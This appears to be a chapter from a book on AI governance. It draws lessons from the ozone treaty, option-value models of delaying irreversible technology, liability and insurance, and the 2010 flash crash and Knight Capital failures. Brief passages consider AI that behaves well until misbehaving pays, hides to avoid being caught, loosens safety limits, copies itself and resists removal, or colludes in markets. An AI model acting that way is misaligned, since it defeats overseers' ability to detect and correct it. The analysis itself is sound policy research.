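The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses of CFCs kept growing. Forecasts of the damage were unreliable. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976, more than 16% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984, so in 1984 the problem seemed to be shrinking.

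In 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted this. The US atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) explains that winds around Antarctica trap very cold air, where clouds form, and that the cloud particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone much faster. NASA's satellites had measured the same low values, but the software flagged them as possible errors because they were so low, so the feedback channel existed but nearly failed.

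Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. At first it only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. In 1990 governments agreed that rich countries would stop completely by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Every country has now ratified the treaty, and its Ozone Secretariat says that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

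The treaty has also needed amending. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. An amendment signed in Kigali in 2016 therefore requires countries to cut HFCs too. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people saw what the proxy had left out and had time to change it.

### How long the healing takes

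The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer every four years. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 everywhere else, if current policies continue. In *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the International Ozone Commission expects the next full assessment at the end of 2026, which may revise these dates.

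The ozone layer may recover later than that, partly because the treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) estimates that emissions of these chemicals could delay recovery by about seven years (range six to eleven). At current emission levels, full recovery would come around 2073, according to the University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer*.

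Recovery in 2073 would come 99 years after the first warning. A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it at an acceptable cost within the lifetimes of those affected. Someone who was 40 when the hole was discovered would be 128 in 2073, so the damage to the ozone layer counts as irreversible for that person, though not for their grandchildren. The treaty also cannot reverse deaths from skin cancer.

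Recovery is also hard to see from one year to the next. The 2025 hole was small and brief, whereas NOAA ranked the 2026 hole seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The 2026 hole was large because the polar vortex, the ring of winds that holds the cold air in place, was unusually strong. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. To separate recovery from weather, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, looked for the pattern of change, by height and season, that falling chemical levels should produce, and found it with high statistical confidence.

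### The world avoided

In 2009, Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened without any treaty, assuming that ozone-depleting chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubles in summer at northern middle latitudes.

The decline is abrupt in the lower stratosphere over the tropics, where ozone hardly changes until about 2053 and then falls to almost nothing within five years. It collapses because the air there has become cold enough for the ozone-destroying reactions that now happen mainly near the poles. An observer who measured only that layer would have had decades of reassuring readings. Stopping CFC production once the collapse began would not have helped quickly, because CFC-12, one of the most common CFCs, has an atmospheric lifetime of roughly a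 century. About 37% of it would still be in the air 100 years after the last release.

Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated in 2015 that the treaty had already prevented a deep ozone hole over the Arctic in 2011. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

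These figures compare the treaty with doing nothing for decades, which overstates its benefit, because people would presumably have acted at some point as sunburn got worse. A comparison with a treaty signed twenty years later would be more useful. It would show a smaller benefit, though still a large one because the chemicals last so long.

The precedent also involved some luck. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry might instead have developed compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought an ozone hole could then have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

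### Why this repair worked

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter, and CFCs were only around 2% of its revenue. Substitutes did the same jobs at a tolerable cost, so people could keep using refrigerators, with a different gas inside. Scientists could measure both the harm and the chemicals causing it. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, and still do. In November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for the next three years, about half of it left over from earlier budgets. Reimann told Chemistry World that the treaty succeeded because scientists, politicians and industry worked closely together.

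The ozone case suggests that harm can be repaired even when the people injured have no political voice. Skin cancer can take decades to develop, and nobody can feel the ozone thinning. Many of the people the Montreal Protocol protects had not been born when it was signed in 1987. Scientists detected the harm, and governments acted largely on forecasts.

Political voice still mattered, but people other than the victims could exercise it. An American environmental group sued the Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs. Scientists could publish findings that DuPont disliked, and legislators held hearings on them. If the chemical companies had controlled the courts and the press, Molina and Rowland's article might have changed little.

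Some of these conditions hold for advanced AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, which makes them easier to regulate than millions of drivers. But AI is the main business of several of those companies, so they have more to lose than DuPont did. There is also no single agreed number that tracks the harm from AI the way ozone readings tracked damage to the ozone layer. And a substitute would have to be as useful as the dangerous system without the danger, which is roughly what alignment researchers are still trying to build.

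Even a good monitoring system has to be maintained. In 2018, monitoring stations helped scientists discover that someone was producing CFC-11 in breach of the treaty. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, countries discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them. Ozone monitoring is shrinking even though nearly every government supports protecting the ozone layer, so monitoring of AI harms that companies would prefer not to publicize is unlikely to be better maintained.

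### What waiting is worth

In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility gives people a reason to wait even if they do not mind taking risks. Their argument was about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry reached a similar result independently. Suppose a government is considering a dam that would flood a wild valley. If it builds now and later learns that the valley was worth more than the dam, it cannot restore the valley, but if it waits, it can still build next year. Comparing the average benefits with the average costs overlooks this difference and makes building now look better than it is.

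Suppose a society can adopt a new technology now or wait one period. Adopting now yields an immediate benefit of 2. The technology then turns out to be worth +20 with probability 0.7, or −30 with probability 0.3. Everyone learns which after the first period, whether or not the society has adopted it.

If adoption cannot be undone, adopting now is worth

2 + (0.7 × 20) − (0.3 × 30) = 2 + 14 − 9 = 7.

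That is better than never adopting, which is worth 0. But a society that waits gives up the first 2, then adopts only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14, twice as much as adopting immediately.

If the society can drop the technology as soon as bad news arrives, it keeps the first 2 and avoids the −30. Adopting now is then worth 2 + 14 = 16, which is better than waiting. The technology and the probabilities are the same as before, so the best choice changes only because the society can now undo its decision.

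In practice, nobody may know in advance whether adoption can be reversed. If the probability that it is irreversible is *η* (eta), adopting now is worth 16 − 9*η*, and waiting is better whenever *η* is above two-ninths, or about 22%. People therefore don't have to be sure that a technology will be hard to remove before they have a reason to hold back, since a one-in-four chance is enough in this example.

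The argument for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If no information arrives, a society that waits faces the same gamble later but misses the first payment. Waiting is then worth only 5, while adopting now is worth 7. If people can learn only by using the technology, the best choice may be a small trial. Putting a tenth of the economy at risk and waiting with the rest is worth (0.1 × 7) + (0.9 × 14) = 13.3, provided the trial reveals as much as full adoption would.

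*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, applies the same idea to governments. Technology often moves faster than lawmakers can, and Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support large efforts to keep regulatory options open. Such efforts can be worthwhile even to people who doubt that regulation is needed now, because an agency takes years to build and an emergency may not leave that much time. One risk is that powers kept in reserve can be misused.

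### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extend this reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If a disaster happens, sectors that have already switched may be unable to switch back, and the damage is greater if the technology is more capable.

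Their rule for the best time to switch compares today's gain with the expected loss. Writing *Q* for the quality of each technology, with *N* for new and *O* for old, a sector should switch when

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now, where *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector. On the right, *μ* is the current belief that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the chance of being stuck with the technology afterwards. The bracket adds up a stuck sector's losses over all later years, which are the output it could have had from the old technology plus the damage (*δ*) beyond what the new technology still produces. The growth rates are *g*, and *ρ* is the rate at which people discount the future.

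As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and more sectors should switch, beginning with those where the technology could do the least damage. The table applies the formula to invented numbers. The new technology starts 25% better than the old one, which improves by 1% a year. There is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives at a rate of 10% a year. Half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges evenly across sectors from 1 to 10 times output, and the discount rate is 5%.

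| Years without disaster | Belief that one is coming | Best adoption if the new technology grows 3% a year | Best adoption if it grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| 20 | 3% | 60% | 37% |
| 30 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At first, nobody should use a technology that is already 25% better. Adoption then begins slowly and speeds up, a pattern that Acemoglu and Lensman find under fairly weak conditions.

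Their most surprising result is in the last column. When the possible damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, at least after an initial period. This is partly because the potential damage also grows faster, and partly because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

Private firms adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. In the small example, a firm that expects to pay a share *s* of the damage of 30 values adopting now at 16 − 9*s*, so it will not wait if *s* is below two-ninths. A firm that would pay for a fifth of the damage adopts immediately, which is worth 14.2 to the firm but only 7 to society. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy and still profitable for the platforms, so social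 media might be among the first sectors to adopt when it should be the last.

A separate tax for each sector could correct this in the model. If a government cannot tell sectors apart that finely, it can still help by banning the technology where it could do the most harm until the risk has fallen far enough.

The model's weakest assumption, when applied to AI, is that each year without an obvious disaster is evidence that none is coming. This holds in the model because a disaster is obvious when it arrives. But Marklund and colleagues' grid agent would also produce quiet years while it loosened the safety limits, and so would a system that behaves well until it can gain from misbehaving. If quiet years are weaker evidence of safety, *μ* should fall more slowly and adoption should be slower still.

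Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn equally fast however widely the technology spreads, an assumption that favours waiting. They defend it by noting that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread, but some failures probably appear only in ordinary use. They also measure damage in lost output, which fits a wave of cyberattacks much better than the end of humanity.

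### Delay also costs lives

Waiting also does permanent harm. If a new AI system would find a treatment for a disease, people will die during the delay whom the treatment could have saved. In the small example, if *D* is the loss from deaths that early adoption would have prevented, waiting is worth 14 − *D*. Adopting now is then better when *D* is above 7, even though adoption is irreversible.

Realistic numbers can support either delaying advanced AI or not delaying it. About 60 million people die each year. If having advanced AI a year earlier prevented 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 600,000 more deaths. Counting only the little over 8 billion people alive today, the delay would offset those deaths if it lowered the probability of human extinction by about 0.007 percentage points. That reduction seems easy to achieve, but a delay might not achieve it, and could even raise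 the risk, if nobody learned anything during it or if it gave a more reckless developer the lead.

The objection shows that waiting isn't always the cautious choice, but not that adoption should be fast everywhere. A model that designs drugs in a laboratory may save many lives with little risk that it can't be removed later, whereas giving AI agents control of a power grid saves few lives quickly and might be hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman's rule of starting with the least dangerous uses captures most of the medical benefit if the two kinds of use can be separated. They may not be separable, because the same general model can often do both.

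### Which harms from AI would be permanent?

Exchanges can cancel trades after a market crash, and a company can usually replace a faulty model with an older version. Most harm from AI systems so far has come from systems that could be fixed, even if the harm to people could not always be undone. Four kinds of harm are more plausibly irreversible.

The clearest example of an irreversible step in AI is the release of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, the release is irreversible for practical purposes, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users can train away the model's safeguards. Whether the harm is also irreversible depends on what the model can do. If it helps criminals find flaws in software, defenders can fix those flaws, perhaps using the same model. If it gives people workable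 instructions for making a dangerous virus, there may be no equivalent repair. The argument for caution is therefore strong for a model with such abilities and weak for one that mostly writes emails.

Entrenched dependence is harder to judge. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might find it impossible to stop using language models even after learning that students were worse off, because teachers would have redesigned their lessons and some skills might have disappeared. But societies have escaped deep dependence before. Whole industries relied on CFCs, and engines relied on leaded petrol, until governments forced a change. In both cases people could replace one ingredient and keep the technology that used it. Dependence on AI would be much harder to reverse if it had also removed people's power to insist on a change, as the theory of gradual disempowerment predicts. This is a serious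 possibility, but there is little direct evidence for it so far.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against people's wishes and people cannot stop them. Carlsmith's system that copies itself to an unknown number of computers is one example. A weak system of this kind might resemble a computer worm, which can linger on neglected machines for years while doing little damage. A system that could earn money, hide and resist removal would be more serious. The case for irreversibility is strong almost by definition for sufficiently capable systems, since they can prevent people from regaining control. People disagree mainly about how likely such a system is, and precedent offers little evidence on this because earlier sources of harm, such as smokestacks, could not act to prevent their own shutdown.

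Extinction is certainly irreversible, and nobody disputes that part. The whole disagreement is about probability, which a record of survived disasters can't settle.

### Why paying afterwards is not enough

Pigou's tax and the neighbours' lawsuit both require that the factory owner can pay $30 a ton and that the neighbours are still there to receive it. Catastrophic harm can make either impossible.

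Suppose a court would hold the firm in the small example liable for the full 30, but the firm has only 6. It can't lose more than 6, so it values adopting now at 2 + 14 − (0.3 × 6) = 14.2 and goes ahead. Full liability has the same effect on this firm as a law that made it pay for a fifth of the damage. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Even a very large company is judgment-proof against a large enough disaster, and it may also expect the government to rescue it.

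The damage from a nuclear accident can far exceed the money set aside to pay for it. American reactor operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund, which together provide roughly $16 billion. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, and the company that ran the plant survived only with public money.

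Insurance can help prevent accidents, because an insurer that would have to pay for them has a reason to inspect the company, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst ones. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else will pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's influence outweighs moral hazard. The most promising cases are catastrophic accidents that hurt people who are not customers, because a company loses fewer sales by endangering strangers than by injuring its buyers, so the market gives it little reason to be careful.

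Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, does not expect this to happen by itself in the AI industry. Policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, and developers are racing each other for market share, often under overconfident founders. Trout therefore proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophe, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each member would then have a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. The rule would forbid a developer from relying on an insurer that it alone owned, because the developer would still bear its own losses.

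This is better than waiting for lawsuits, because insurers charge premiums and carry out inspections before an accident happens. But an insurer can't lose more than it could be made to pay, so if a policy covers $20 billion, the insurer has the same financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident as a $20 trillion one. It would also have to set premiums for an event that has never happened. Mutual ownership adds another problem, because the members who should demand safety from each other would also have to pay for it.

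Taxes have a similar problem with measurement. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) see promise in taxing things that can be counted, such as the electricity and water that data centres use. Utilities already meter both, and data centres can raise the bills of people nearby. A tax could make companies use less and compensate those residents. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that harms such as discrimination or lost privacy may be poorly suited to taxation.

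A government would have to tax the risk of a catastrophe in advance. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 8 billion people, and the government values each life at a low $1 million. The correct tax is $800 billion a year. It falls to $8 billion if the true probability is a hundred times lower, and rises to $80 trillion, which no company could pay, if it is a hundred times higher. Experts would have to supply the probability, and they disagree by at least that much, so the tax would in effect be either a ban or a modest fee. A more practical use for such a tax is to pay for oversight, which Faivre and Cen also recommend.

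Some economists still prefer to let the courts handle harm after it happens. Joshua Gans finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. A regulator who acts early has to guess which uses will be harmful and may ban good ones, whereas a court can look at what happened. This argument is persuasive for ordinary accidents by solvent companies. It also fits the small example, where adopting immediately was the best choice as long as people could reverse it.

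The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extending liability further. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court could add punitive damages for the risk the company took. If an accident did $1 million of harm and the company had run a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million in punitive damages. The company would then pay before a catastrophe that could bankrupt it or leave no one to sue it. This works only if dangerous systems have small, visible accidents before large ones, and if courts can estimate the larger risk. If a system was careful to avoid being caught, courts would have no small accident to judge.

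If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff, court or insurer. If it only took control from people, a court might issue a judgment that nobody could enforce. Measures against such harms therefore have to work beforehand. Examples include tests before release, bans on particular uses, and proposed limits on the speed of AI development.

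## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 and harm faster than human response

A remedy can also come too late because the machine has already finished acting. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* on 6 May 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can in principle criticize and redirect any machine they build, but that the criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant" (Wiener, 1960). For example, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before being able to brake.

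Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient may have good muscles but still fall over because they can't sense where their limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a very fast machine may have a working switch but no way of knowing in time when to use it. Wiener's example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

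Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. His main argument, quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, was that a machine has no will and, malfunctions aside, only carries out intentions that came from its programmer. Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, still preferred an earlier, calmer paper by Wiener.

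Samuel's description fits the trading programs of 2010, which followed rules that people had written. But Wiener's problem can arise without the machine having a will, if it follows a rule that turns out to be wrong and acts faster than people can notice. This happened in the American stock market on 6 May 2010, fifty years to the day after Wiener's article was published.

### What happened between 2:32 and 3:00

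The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, reconstructed the day in a joint staff report. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion.

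At 2:32 the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a further fall in shares. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

The rule used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, which is usually reasonable because a busy market has many buyers. But many of the first buyers that afternoon were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold what they buy for a very short time. At about 2:41 they began selling the contracts they had bought, largely to each other. Volume rose sharply, so the Waddell & Reed program sold faster. If volume triples from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, a 9% rule raises sales from 1,800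 to 5,400 a minute, even if no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

The E-mini lost about 3% in the four minutes before 2:45. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

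At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds because they calculated that a cascade of stop orders would move the price too far. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down to the next investor's level. Traders could still send orders during the pause, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then climbed.

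Individual shares had no comparable pause across all exchanges. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading so that staff could check whether the strange prices were real. This was sensible for each firm, but it removed most of the remaining buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at stub quotes, placeholder bids, often of a cent, that dealers posted only to meet a duty to quote. Accenture shares fell from about $40 to one cent within minutes. A few other shares traded at $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close.

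By 3:00 p.m. most prices were back near where they had been. In the preceding 20 minutes, investors had made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values. The exchanges cancelled those trades after the market closed, but an investor who had sold at half price got nothing back because a 50% drop fell short of the 60% threshold.

### The argument over causes

Regulators first blamed the large sale for triggering the crash in an already fragile market. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) described the sale as the point at which markets "went into shock", but insisted there was no single culprit.

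The futures exchange's owner objected that the sale was legitimate hedging and made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. The second figure is a weak defence, because the program was designed to stay near 9%. The timing is a better defence, because the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the low and the other 40,000 while prices were recovering. The data firm Nanex also examined the fund's trades and found that the program had placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them.

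CME Group, the exchange's owner, also pointed out that at the height of the crisis the E-mini's price range within a minute was as little as a fifth of the range of the main exchange-traded fund tracking the same index. CME Group took this as a sign that its market was deeper and more resilient. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the difference is consistent with trading having paused in the E-mini and not in the fund.

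Academic studies differ on what caused the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell, which suggests that ordinary behaviour became harmful once buyers were scarce. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that trading had grown dangerously one-sided over the hours before the crash, though other economists dispute the measure they used. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) emphasize a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps futures and share prices in line.

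In 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, to create a false impression of supply. For more than two hours on 6 May, his orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell E-minis. He pleaded guilty in 2016 and, after helping the government, was sentenced to a year's home confinement in 2020. His plea proves that he manipulated the market, but his part in the crash is less certain. He had used similar methods on many days without a crash, and he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

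The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation and another five years to find Sarao, and experts still disagree about the cause. The pause worked without an explanation because engineers had chosen its trigger in advance, and the computers only had to detect a dangerous price movement. It also helped that people were willing to buy once they had a moment to look. A pause would not have produced a rebound if the assets had really been worthless.

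### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012.

Knight had written new code for the system that split customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The code reused a setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, where the setting still turned on Power Peg. In 2005 Knight had also moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, without retesting Power Peg. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests it had already filled.

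Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the phrase "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the open, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to the system sending the orders, and staff watching the monitoring screen had to know the limit already. Engineers tried to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

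Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that blocked orders would have stopped the system in about a second, or within ten seconds if the system had started at a tenth of the speed.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the stocks, so Knight had to sell the rest at a loss. It survived on emergency investment and merged with a rival the next year. Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, but Knight bore most of the cost, so Pigou's remedy was already largely in place. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident but failed to because nobody there knew the danger existed.

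Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### The repair

As a quick first fix after the 2010 crash, the SEC and the exchanges agreed to halt trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Investment Executive's *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* notes that about 30 of those shares had fallen that far on 6 May. Regulators later banned stub quotes and introduced three lasting protections.

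Price bands, in force since 2013, prevent trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band is 5% above or below that average during the main part of the day. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can sell it below $38, so an order to sell for a cent has to wait. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange stops trading that share for five minutes.

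Market-wide halts now stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day. Similar rules had existed since the crash of 1987, but in 2010 a 10% fall did not trigger a halt if it happened after 2:30 p.m. The S&P 500 fell by more than 8% during the 2010 crash, which would have triggered a halt under today's rule.

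Pre-trade risk checks reject dangerous orders before they reach an exchange. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to block orders that are clearly mistaken or would exceed a set financial limit, and requiring their chief executives to certify the controls each year. Knight was already subject to this rule in August 2012. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

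### How well the safeguards have worked

The bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when they caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. They prevented one-cent trades, but while some shares were halted, dealers could not work out the value of the exchange-traded funds that held them. Some funds briefly traded far below the value of their holdings. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a halt.

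In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the 7% rule halted trading across the whole American stock market on four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. Shares still fell heavily, and the S&P 500 closed 12% down on 16 March. That fall doesn't mean the halts failed, because they exist to stop disorderly selling and cannot reduce the economic damage of a pandemic.

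A badly chosen threshold can do damage. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5% and closing it for the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on two of its first four days under the rule, the second time within half an hour of opening. After the first halt, investors had reason to sell before a further fall closed the market for the day. China suspended the rule on the night of the second closure.

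Pre-trade checks have had mixed results. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The rest went to a program that sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order, and European markets fell suddenly. The trader had clicked past a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. Warnings that depended on a person's attention failed here, as they had at Knight, but the automatic block prevented most of the damage.

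The safeguards can also fail. In June 2024 a fault in the software that publishes price bands let Berkshire Hathaway shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, appear to trade at about $185. The exchange cancelled the trades. In April 2025 a false report that President Trump would suspend tariffs helped send the S&P 500 more than 8% above its low for the morning, before the White House denied the report. The market-wide rule was not triggered because it applies only to falls.

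These episodes are decent evidence that automatic limits prevent absurd prices and give people time to think. It is harder to estimate how many crashes the limits have prevented, because nobody can observe the same trading day without them.

### What made a pause possible

Trading in American shares passes through a limited number of exchanges and brokers, and regulators have legal power over them. Regulators can therefore make a trading halt apply everywhere at once, as halts do today. A pause on only one exchange can move the problem to others. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a share that moved too fast, but routing programs could send the orders to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers.

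The trigger is also a number that everyone can see. A price is an imperfect measure of harm, but nobody disputes that a share of Accenture is worth more than a cent. And exchanges can cancel a trade because it is an entry in a record and they know who was on each side.

Fourth, the programs did not resist when trading in the E-mini stopped. None tried to persuade the exchange to reopen or hid its orders from the monitoring system. Stopping also caused little disruption. Markets close every night, so everyone who depends on them can cope with 15 minutes without trading.

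One of these conditions was missing in the cryptocurrency crash of 10 October 2025. Prices were public and the trading programs were no more sophisticated than those on Wall Street, but no authority could halt all the exchanges together. After Trump threatened new tariffs on China, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of bets that traders had made with borrowed money. Those sales pushed prices down and forced more sales.

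### AI agents in financial markets

Regulators have fairly quickly become more worried about AI trading. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's own assessment that month covered the danger of many agents reacting to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

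Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, set out possible responses in June. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. She suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could include public goals, and whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to approve everything an agent does.

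The Bank of England is trying to find out how such agents behave before they control much money. It rejected a parliamentary committee's complaint that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests focus on herding, where many traders make the same move together. *Project Logos* (2026), run jointly by the Bank for International Settlements, the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market.

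Whether AI agents will herd is uncertain. In laboratory versions of classic herding experiments, language models relied on their own information more than people did, but researchers could make them follow the crowd by telling them to maximize profit. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues conclude in *Ex Machina* that the type of AI strongly affects financial stability, so results for one kind of agent may not apply to another. Many human traders think the issue is distant. They told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They may be right, but they have a personal interest in believing so.

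AI traders on a regulated exchange would face the same price bands and trading halts as any other program. These safeguards should work on a sudden crash whatever caused it, but they may do less about gradual manipulation. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research in which well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who buy because prices have been rising. A price that climbs slowly for this reason might never leave its band.

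### Can the same approach work outside markets?

Safeguards can run at machine speed too. An exchange checks an order against its price band far faster than a person could read it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a faster optimizer is no more dangerous if the checks speed up in proportion. A company can give a purchasing agent a spending limit, cap the emails it sends per hour, or delay its deletions by a day. None of these rules requires anyone to understand why the agent went wrong. Knight's accident suggests that simple limits could prevent some very expensive failures, provided they block the action and don't just display a warning.

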